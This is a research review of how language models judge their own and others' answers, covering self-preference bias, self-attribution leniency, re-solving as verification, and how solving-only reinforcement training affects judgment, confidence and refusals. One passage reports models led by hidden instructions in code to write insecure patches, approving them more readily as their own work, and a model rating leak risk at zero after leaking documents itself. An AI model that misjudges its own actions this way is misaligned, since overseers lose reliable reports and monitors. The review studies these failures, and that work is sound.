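Because $D_j$ compares rankings of the same answer by different judges, a model does not score highly just by writing good answers. But the measure cannot show which judge is right. For example, a model that values completeness may write long answers and rank long answers highly. To show that self-preference causes mistakes, researchers need answers they know are worse.

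Earlier studies counted how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer over another model's better one. But a judge might do this only because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and compared how often the judge voted for each.

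On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when neither answer was the judge's own, so most of it was poor judgment on hard questions rather than a preference for the judge's own answers. On one set of mathematics problems, for instance, Llama-3.1-70B chose its own wrong answer 28% of the time and other models' wrong answers about as often.

Some models gave more excess votes to their own wrong answers than others did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, this excess rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 percentage points at 3 billion weights to 19 at 72 billion. Asking judges to reason before voting reduced the excess in some cases and increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

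*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this preference depends on writing style by removing style from the comparison. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and the same models then scored the selections. The models' choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

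Two judges gave nearly every selection the same few scores. The other eight favored their own selections by only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for selection quality and judge strictness. This suggests that self-preference in other studies depends partly on wording, although choosing story elements is very different from solving a problem with one right answer.

### Commitment to an earlier answer

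Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied ten models that rated their own work, including code patches for real software problems. They compared three arrangements:

- **New conversation:** The patch appears in the user's message.
- **Previous turn:** The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** The model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

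Software tests determined which patches worked. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Ratings rose most for failing patches, whereas an equal rise for every patch would have left the AUROC unchanged.

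Placing a patch in the earlier reply was usually not enough to cause this leniency, since ratings generally rose much less or not at all when the patch came from another model. Ratings rose most when the model had written the patch itself, so the leniency may depend partly on how familiar the text is to the model.

This leniency can have serious consequences. In one test, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code files that led models to write insecure patches. The models were five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking the documents itself. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently make it less lenient.

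Telling a model who wrote a patch affected its rating much less than where the patch appeared in the conversation. In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In Chae and colleagues' story task, labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points out of seven, regardless of who had made it. The two effects are close in size, averaging about 7% of the scale in the story task and typically less than 5% for patches. In Ansari and colleagues' medical ranking task, revealing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places.

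*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. This shortfall averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a model was made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", it corrected some of its own errors, so it could recognise them but did not do so unprompted.

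Song found little evidence of commitment. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its work only slightly better in a new session than in the original one, and the difference was not significant. But Song had planted the errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards mistakes they had made themselves.

### Checking by solving again

The habit of checking an answer by solving the problem again can make a judge lenient towards its own errors even if it has no preference for its own work. Suppose it accepts an answer only when its new solution matches. If $q(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and each attempt is independent, it accepts its own errors with probability

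$$\frac{\sum_{a \text{ wrong}} q(a)^2}{\sum_{a \text{ wrong}} q(a)}.$$

For errors by another model, which gives answer $a$ with probability $s(a)$, the probability is

$$\frac{\sum_{a \text{ wrong}} s(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_{a \text{ wrong}} s(a)}.$$

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. Model A answers 17 in 70% of attempts and 12 in the other 30%. Model B answers 12 in 50% of attempts, 23 in 40% and 17 in 10%. If A checks an answer by solving the problem again and accepting the answer only if the two match, it accepts 70% of its own errors but only 14% of B's, because the two models usually make different mistakes.

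Solving the question again can also explain why the medical models favoured their own right answers. A model's right answers come mostly from questions that it usually gets right, so a second attempt tends to confirm them. The preference for right answers in the table may therefore not be a preference for the model's own style.

Jin and colleagues tested how often a model repeats its error on a second attempt. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, they asked the model that gave it to solve the question again without seeing its first answer. Of the new answers, 8% were right and 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. When models judged answers by solving the question again in this way, they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% with ordinary self-judging.

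A judge can instead check an answer directly, for example by working backwards from it. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared direct checking with solving again in three small models, using 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the results for each model's first check of its first answer, and the balanced accuracy they imply.

| Model | Method | Right answers accepted | Errors detected | Balanced accuracy |
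|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 87.3% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct checking | 77.3% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 90.2% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Direct checking | 76.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 91.2% | 56.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Direct checking | 82.8% | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Direct checking caught more errors in all three models but also rejected more correct answers. Balanced accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell by almost 6 points in the third. Across all the checks in a response, plain accuracy was 73% to 80% for solving again and 58% to 66% for direct checking. Direct checking therefore reduces the bias towards accepting answers, but these results do not show that it improves judgment overall.

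Models also often re-solve a problem even when told only to check the answer. When Ma and colleagues gave four larger models this instruction, only 44% to 61% of the checks were done without re-solving.

A more specific check worked better on the medical images. In the method Jin and colleagues propose, a model that accepts an answer solves the question again without seeing that answer. The model then turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a finding is on the left or the right. It answers this question without seeing either answer, and still accepts the first one only if the new observation supports it.

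With this method, the models accepted an average of 39.5% of wrong answers, down from more than 70%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 56% to 61%, so the models were not just rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike. On the dataset of expert-level medical questions, however, no method did much better than guessing.

### Tests on other models' answers

Developers often test judges on a fixed set of answers from other models or people, which can overstate how well a judge evaluates its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99, even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who saw only this result would miss the drop to 0.92 or 0.89 when models judge their own patches, and might set the approval threshold too low.

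Starting a new conversation for each verdict reduces a model's commitment to its earlier answer, but doesn't remove blind spots that affect both its solving and its judging. The medical judges saw every answer in a new conversation and still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. At the odds ratios in that study, a judge that detects 60% of other models' errors would detect only 15% to 39% of comparable errors of its own.

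A test of self-judging therefore needs answers the model has just produced, in the kind of conversation it will have in use. Having several models judge the same answers also helps distinguish a blind spot from errors that are hard to detect. For example, Gemini's low error-detection rate on its own work would look like clear evidence of a blind spot if GPT-5 had not judged the same solutions.

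## What happens to a model's judgment when it is trained only to solve?

Training a model only to solve problems made its judgment somewhat worse in most before-and-after comparisons, but in several its judgment stayed the same or improved. The outcome depends partly on whose answers the model judges and what kind of problem it learned to solve. The main experiments scored verdicts or choices between two answers, so they provide little evidence about written critiques.

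### Four experiments

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 steps of GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. They tested the models' judgment on a fixed set of solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, with four models that earlier projects had derived from it by training on visual problems. On two benchmarks, each model chose the better of two responses to a question about an image. The researchers also trained the base model as a judge and then trained that judge to solve problems.

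In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on 14 million example responses. They used GRPO to train five copies on one kind of task each, including mathematics, and a sixth copy on all five kinds. Each model judged its own answers on four benchmarks, first from the final answer alone and then from the full reasoning.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny networks from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, without natural language. After each step of a solution, the network labels the step right or wrong and tries again if the label is "wrong". The networks first learned to label steps from correct examples. GRPO training then rewarded only the final answer.

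The scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better in every row. "Before" is the score before solving-only training. For the first four vision-language models, it is the score of their shared base model.

| Study | Model | What the score measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy on another model's solutions | 45.58 | 45.95 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on another model's solutions | 59.82 | 55.19 |
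| | Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on another model's solutions | 64.46 | 68.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | MM-Eureka-7B | Choosing the better of two responses | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| | ThinkLite-VL-7B | Choosing the better of two responses | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| | VL-Rethinker-7B | Choosing the better of two responses | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| | Vision-R1-7B | Choosing the better of two responses | 61.3 | 32.3 |
| | Judge, then trained to solve | Choosing the better of two responses | 68.1 | 62.9 |
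| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Accuracy on own final answers | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Accuracy on own full reasoning | 83.3 | 77.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 million weights | Own wrong steps detected | 97.6 | 44.5 |
| | 4 million weights | Own right steps accepted | 76.4 | 98.2 |
| | 16 million weights | Own wrong steps detected | 98.6 | 90.7 |
| | 16 million weights | Own right steps accepted | 86.1 | 98.9 |

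### Judging other models' answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in judgment. Their 7-billion-weight model is a poor fit for this conclusion, because its judging score rose 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained when they trained it to judge instead. The 3-billion-weight model lost 4.6 points, and the average change across the three sizes is close to zero. The differences between sizes could be chance variation between training runs, or larger models may benefit more from practice at solving. The smallest model's results do little to settle which explanation is right, because both before and after training it scored lower than the 50% or more it would have scored by always giving the more common verdict.

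All four solving-trained vision-language models judged worse than their base model, but the size of the drop varied widely. MM-Eureka declined on only one of the two benchmarks and improved on the other, from 50.7% to 53.8%. Vision-R1 had the largest drop, but solving-only training may not be the cause, because the model had learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, before its reinforcement learning. Its score of 32.3% is well below the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random between two responses, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable choice.

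The order-of-training test is cleaner because Wang and colleagues controlled both stages. Training on 40,000 comparisons between responses raised the base model's judging score from 61.3 to 68.1. They then trained this judge with GRPO on 70,000 visual problems. Its score fell to 62.9, erasing about three quarters of the gain, with declines on both benchmarks.

The model's average score on the other visual benchmarks barely rose, from 56.41 to 56.53, so the loss looks more like a side effect of practising something else than a trade of one ability for another. ThinkLite, which learned from the same 70,000 problems without the earlier training as a judge, lost 4.1 points, similar to this model's 5.2.

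ThinkLite was still somewhat useful as a judge after solving-only training. When it chose among 128 answers from a model derived from it, its choices beat a majority vote by 0.4 to 0.9 points on each of five benchmarks. The base model beat the vote by 0.5 to 1.9 points, although it was choosing among a different model's answers.

### Judging the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues also measured self-judging, but only in their smallest model. Over 1,000 steps of solving-only training, the model became better at solving but no more accurate at judging its own answers. The researchers then combined a majority vote over the model's answers with its verdicts on them. Adding the verdicts lowered accuracy across four benchmarks by an average of 0.9 points before the training and 0.8 points after it. Because the verdicts didn't help even before training, the model had little judging ability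 to lose.

In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the opening steps of solutions, and the models continued from there. Solving-only training barely increased how often the models recovered and reached the right answer.

The Qwen3 model in *To Mix or To Merge* was a much better judge at the start. Before mathematics training, it scored 11.5 points higher when it saw the full reasoning than when it saw only the final answer. After training, the two scores were almost equal, because its score with the reasoning had fallen by 6 points and its score with the answer alone had risen by 5.

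The effect on judging full reasoning varied with the kind of problem. The score fell by about 6 points after training on coding and by 4 after training on following instructions, and it did not change after training on science. It rose by 7.8 points to 91.1 after training on tasks that require calling software tools over several turns. The researchers suggest that such tasks require a model to keep checking the tools' responses, so it practises checking even though the training doesn't reward its verdicts.

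The copy trained on all five kinds of task scored 58.1, the lowest of all. Across nine models, better solvers tended to be worse at judging full reasoning (correlation −0.53). But nine models is a small sample, and the correlation weakens without the copy trained on all five kinds of task.

For larger models, the closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested models with up to 72 billion weights. They compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with the finished versions, which Qwen's developers had trained further. The finished models accepted more of their own wrong answers and rejected fewer of their own right ones. Filtering answers by their own verdicts also helped less, but their verdicts on answers from other model families were more useful. The developers' training included GRPO but was not aimed only at solving, so the comparison cannot show what a solving reward does by itself.

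### Why a solving reward can favour acceptance

The small networks also shifted towards acceptance, and the cause is easier to trace in them. On multiplication problems with six to eight digits, GRPO reduced the 4-million-weight network's rejection rate for correct steps from 23.6% to 1.8%, but raised its acceptance rate for wrong steps from 2.4% to 55.5%. Across both tasks, Yu and colleagues found 25 cases in which wrongful rejections fell by more than five percentage points, and wrongful acceptances rose in 20 of them.

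In these networks, verdicts are part of the solution. A rejected step has to be tried again, so verdicts affect whether the network reaches the right answer, and a reward for the answer therefore acts on them too. Yu and colleagues derive the expected number of attempts needed to reach a correct answer:

$$\bar T = \frac{n}{(1-\mu)\,e_+ + \mu\,(1-e_-)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the solution, and $\mu$ is the chance that a proposed step is right. The network accepts a share $e_+$ of wrong steps and rejects a share $e_-$ of right steps. The denominator is the chance that it accepts a proposed step.

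For the 4-million-weight network, $\mu$ was 77.6% before GRPO and 89.9% after. The formula gives 1.67 attempts per solution step before and 1.07 after. Attempts are limited during training, so a network that keeps rejecting right steps may run out before it finishes. Accepting a wrong step also loses the reward, but wrong steps become rarer as solving improves. The shift toward accepting steps is also easy to learn. Yu and colleagues note that changing a few weights in the output layer is enough to make "right" the more likely label.

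To test the explanation, they let the network skip its checks and replaced its verdicts with correct ones, adding errors at fixed rates. After 25 rounds of training, the network checked 59.8% of its steps when 10% of correct steps were rejected, and none when 40% were. In both cases 10% of wrong steps were accepted, so the higher rate of rejecting correct steps caused the difference.

The 4-million-weight network's balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 71%, but the 16-million-weight network's rose from 92% to 95% because it accepted many more right steps and only a few more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues describe the outcome as exchanging one kind of error for another without improving the judge, which fits the smaller network but not the larger one.

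Self-checking still became less useful in both networks. Before GRPO, letting them reject their own steps raised accuracy by 5.3 points in the smaller network and 11.5 in the larger. After GRPO, it added 3.4 and 5.9 points. The larger network may have gained less because it had fewer errors left to catch.

Large language models often check their work while solving, and a reward for the final answer could affect those checks in the same way. A tendency to approve steps might then carry over to when the model judges answers in a separate prompt. That would fit the leniency that Lu and colleagues found, but neither study tests whether this happens.

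### Lost output format

A model trained only to solve might keep its judgment but stop giving verdicts in a usable form. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by rewarding the base model only for writing its reasoning first and then marking its answer. It scored 62.6 on judging, compared with 62.0 for the untrained model prompted to use the same format, so the format itself does no harm. But this training used judging prompts, so the model kept practising how to state a choice, which it would not do in solving-only training. The solving-trained vision-language models may therefore still have lost the ability to give verdicts in a usable form, and Vision-R1 probably did.

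That explanation is less natural for the model trained on all five kinds of task in *To Mix or To Merge*. When judging answers to instruction-following problems, it scored 80.5 if it saw only the final answer and 27.5 if it saw the full reasoning. The first score shows that it could still give verdicts. About 94% of its answers to these problems were right, so a score of 27.5 means it failed to accept at least 70% of the right ones. This is the opposite of the small networks' leniency, although long reasoning in the prompt may have disrupted the form of its verdicts.

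### Changed base rates

A judge's score can change simply because the share of right answers changes. This doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' table results or Wang and colleagues' benchmark results, because the answers being judged stayed the same. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring right and wrong steps separately.

A higher share of right answers can explain much of the apparent improvement in judging final answers in *To Mix or To Merge*. On AIME problems, mathematics training raised solving accuracy from 56% to 78% and the judging score from 72.9 to 81.2. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and detects 51% of errors, both before and after training, would produce both judging scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judging score rose by 12.6 points, and an unchanged but very lenient judge would also produce that rise.

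The larger share of right answers can't fully explain the decline in judging full reasoning. On GPQA, that score fell from 73.4 to 56.2 while the share of right answers rose from 43% to 58%. If the judge had kept the same acceptance and error-detection rates, this rise could have lowered its score by at most 10 points, so at least 7 of the 17 points must have another cause.

### Harder errors

Those 7 points could come from the subtler errors that better solvers make. This can't explain the results for the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model or for the judge that Wang and colleagues trained to solve, because each judged a fixed set of answers. In the small networks, subtler errors could account for some of the extra wrongful acceptances, but not for the drop in wrongful rejections.

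Lu and colleagues' results fit well with the explanation that the remaining errors are harder to detect. The models they tested became more useful judges of answers from other model families, so the weaker results on their own answers do not reflect a general loss of judgment. The finished Qwen3 models also wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If those phrases reflect real checks, the models may already have corrected the errors they could detect, leaving fewer to find when they judge their answers separately.

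Lu and colleagues had base models and their finished versions judge each other's answers. This comparison could distinguish errors that are harder to detect from a decline in judgment, but they averaged the results with those for all the pairs of models from different families.

### Ordinary forgetting

Solving-only training may harm judgment because it harms many skills it doesn't train. The base vision-language model completed 2.7% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, while the four solving-trained models completed none. Other untrained skills survived, however. ThinkLite's score on questions about videos rose from 49.3 to 51.5, although its training problems covered mathematics, still images and charts.

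A model does not always forget how to judge, either. The Qwen3 model trained on calling software tools became a better judge without practicing verdicts. Its score for judging full reasoning on the AIME problems rose from 91.8 to 95.3. Changed base rates do not explain this improvement, because its solving accuracy on those problems barely changed, from 56.0% to 57.6%. Forgetting also does not explain why the small networks were lenient, since they gave verdicts throughout their training.

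General forgetting remains a plausible explanation for the result of Wang and colleagues' order-of-training test. The pairs of responses stayed the same, so changed base rates or harder errors can't explain the result, but a model that had first learned some other skill might have lost that skill in the same way.

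## Does training to solve make a model overconfident?

Training a model only to solve problems tends to make it overconfident and less likely to refuse questions it cannot answer. The evidence is more consistent for refusals, which the reward acts on directly, than for confidence, since some measurements show no increase in overconfidence. However, models that reason at length before answering state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, and the reasoning seems to explain most of that advantage.

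### Why guessing pays

If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly, its expected rewards under a right-or-wrong reward are

$$E[\text{reward} \mid \text{guess}] = p, \qquad E[\text{reward} \mid \text{abstain}] = 0.$$

Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam that gives no marks for blank answers, where a student never scores worse by bluffing.

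GRPO uses this difference to update the weights. If a group of eight responses to a hard problem contains one lucky right answer, five wrong answers and two refusals, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the wrong answers and refusals each get about −0.38. The update therefore makes the lucky answer more likely and penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

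When training rewards only correct solutions, every response to an impossible problem earns zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Training does encourage the model to attempt hard problems that it sometimes gets right. If the model then refuses fewer impossible questions, it has generalized from those hard problems to impossible ones.

### How the reward affects confidence

When a model is trained only to solve problems, refusing to answer affects its reward, but stating a confidence does not, and the model usually doesn't state one. Any change in the confidence numbers it gives later is a side effect of the training.

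The reward acts directly on the probabilities with which the model produces its answers. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. A model that outputs A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has perfectly calibrated probabilities, and it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always outputs A is overconfident, because it gives A a probability of 100%, but it is right 70% of the time and so earns more reward.

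Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state this more generally. For a problem $x$, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses,

$$J = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y \mid x),$$

and they conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, since a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. The reward permits such concentration without requiring it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, locate the cause in the updates instead: each one shifts probability towards responses with even a slight advantage, and many updates in a row can bring them close to certainty.

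### Earlier findings on post-training

Post-training, the stage after pretraining, had a reputation for harming calibration before RLVR became common. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues examined models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recounts that these models looked miscalibrated but that adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely fixed the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as showing that base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made calibration worse even where accuracy improved.

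Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a probability by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 60% becomes 55%. The order of the confidences stays the same, so if temperature scaling repairs a model's calibration, training had inflated the confidences without destroying the information in them.

Moon found mostly this kind of inflation in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Preference training raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points but hardly changed their accuracy. After temperature scaling, the models were about as well calibrated as before preference training, and their AUROC had changed by less than 0.02.

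On open factual questions, the damage was greater. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Each base model made 38 to 104 of these errors, and each post-trained version made 560 to 2,061. Chat formatting explains part of the increase, but when the researchers removed it in a separate comparison of three model pairs, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models.

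These increases come from whole post-training pipelines. Huang and colleagues trace them mainly to training the model to imitate example responses and then to preference training, so a model can become overconfident without being rewarded for solving problems. The effect of that reward has to be measured separately.

### Confidence after solving-only training

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a correctness reward, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the text often lacked the answer. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows its scores before and after training.

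| Training task | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on the trained tasks and rose on the others, although the model's confidence rose by about the same amount on both. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On HotpotQA, this implies an average confidence of about 93% before training and 100% after. Confidence rose by 7 points and accuracy by 23, so the gap shrank by 16. On the six other datasets, confidence also rose from about 93% to 100%, but accuracy barely changed,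 so the gap grew.

The Brier scores confirm this reading. If a model is 100% confident in every answer, its Brier score and ECE both equal its error rate. After training on HotpotQA, all three were 0.37 on that task and 0.46 on the others. Because the confidence no longer varied, AUROC was exactly 0.50, even though ECE improved. The base model's AUROC was only 0.54, so training removed little useful information.

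Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and tested it on AIME problems. To avoid mistaking higher accuracy for better calibration, they report the overconfident part of ECE, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This part rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. If few answers were underconfident, these figures imply that accuracy rose about half as much as confidence.

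Xie and colleagues found no such harm in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to a class label, or to "Yes" when it judged its own answer. Across seven tasks, GRPO lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.135, raised accuracy by 2.4 points and left AUROC almost unchanged (0.806 to 0.809). They attribute the lower ECE to the higher accuracy. But this is a weak test of solving-only training, because the training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, and the developer had already trained the model with GRPO.

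Their starting model does show that sharpened confidence can be hard to use even when the AUROC is good. In a trivia test, the system looked up a question whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to about 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. A person who wanted to check half of the answers could not have selected them with any threshold in that range.

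The effect also depends on when researchers measure the model's confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and measured how sharply its next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options. When measured before the model began to reason, this confidence predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.594 before training and 0.320 after. The trained model therefore tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

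The same kind of confidence became more useful after training when it was measured over finished solutions. When Li and colleagues kept the most confident 10% of the trained model's solutions and took a majority vote among them, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all solutions. The same filter added only 0.2 points for the model before training. Most of the improvement came from two small sets of AIME problems, so its size is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of the model's ability to judge its own work. Solving-only training seems to have made the model's early confidence misleading while leaving signs of error in the text it wrote afterward.

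### Refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training models only to solve problems makes them answer questions that have no answer. They trained four models with up to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They then gave the models problems with a missing condition or a contradiction, and factual questions that nobody can answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

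Refusals fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The relative drop is large partly because refusals were already rare. Averaged over the three test sets, no model refused much more than 20% of the time before training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two kinds of training.

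| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

In the three larger models, the mixture raised refusals far above their level before training. The smallest model refused most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mixture. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 0 to 5 points, but it fell by up to 10 on a set of only 40 problems.

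This result favours incentives over capacity as the explanation, because the same networks could both solve and refuse once the reward covered both. But the mixture rewards refusal only when a problem has no answer, which teaches a narrower skill than admitting doubt. A model that refuses a solvable problem still gets no reward, even if it had little chance of solving it. The study also tested solvable questions only in mathematics, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many answerable ones.

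*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that, on answerable questions, gave full credit for either a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for an error. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Maximizing this reward would mean abstaining whenever there is any doubt, yet the model still answered many such questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives full reward for a refusal only if the model also identifies what information is missing.

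A refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, so it does not by itself show good judgment. Moon told 12 versions of open models that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that limit, raising the stated credit from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it changed the rate by less than a percentage point. Shi and colleagues used the same instruction before and after training, so they measured the drop in refusals fairly, but the rates themselves could be quite different with another prompt.

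### Thinking longer and training on correctness

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the results on overconfidence. It compares six reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary models built on the same base. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying error, which would affect six of the comparisons.

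The two groups of results can both be true if training on correctness raises confidence while careful reasoning at answer time corrects it. Testing this requires varying the reasoning while keeping the weights fixed, as Yoon and colleagues did with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on trivia questions. In one test, they removed the alternatives and reversals from the model's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. In another, they removed the reasoning altogether.

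| Model | Reasoning before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supporting steps only | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 0.150 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Its usual short reasoning | 0.129 | 0.769 |

Without its exploration of alternatives, the reasoning model was slightly worse calibrated than its ordinary counterpart. Its accuracy stayed at about 73%, so solving fewer questions does not explain the difference. Deleting every argument against an answer could itself make a model too confident, which may exaggerate the effect.

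In the opposite test, which does not have this problem, the researchers gave ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning to imitate, without changing any weights. All three models became better calibrated on both datasets. GLM-4-32B improved most on trivia, where its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Longer reasoning alone doesn't produce this benefit, since adding "Wait" to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve their calibration.

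Damani and colleagues also varied the reasoning of their model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA, while keeping its weights fixed. When they prompted it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on the trained task and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tasks, where 0.39 is about the base model's level. Rewarding accurate confidence during training lowered ECE on the trained task much further, to 0.09, even without the analysis.

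This analysis may have helped so little because it came after the model had settled on an answer. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that removing explicit reasoning about confidence had only a minor effect compared with removing the exploration of alternatives. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only to solve averaged 92 tokens per HotpotQA response, which left little room to explore alternatives.

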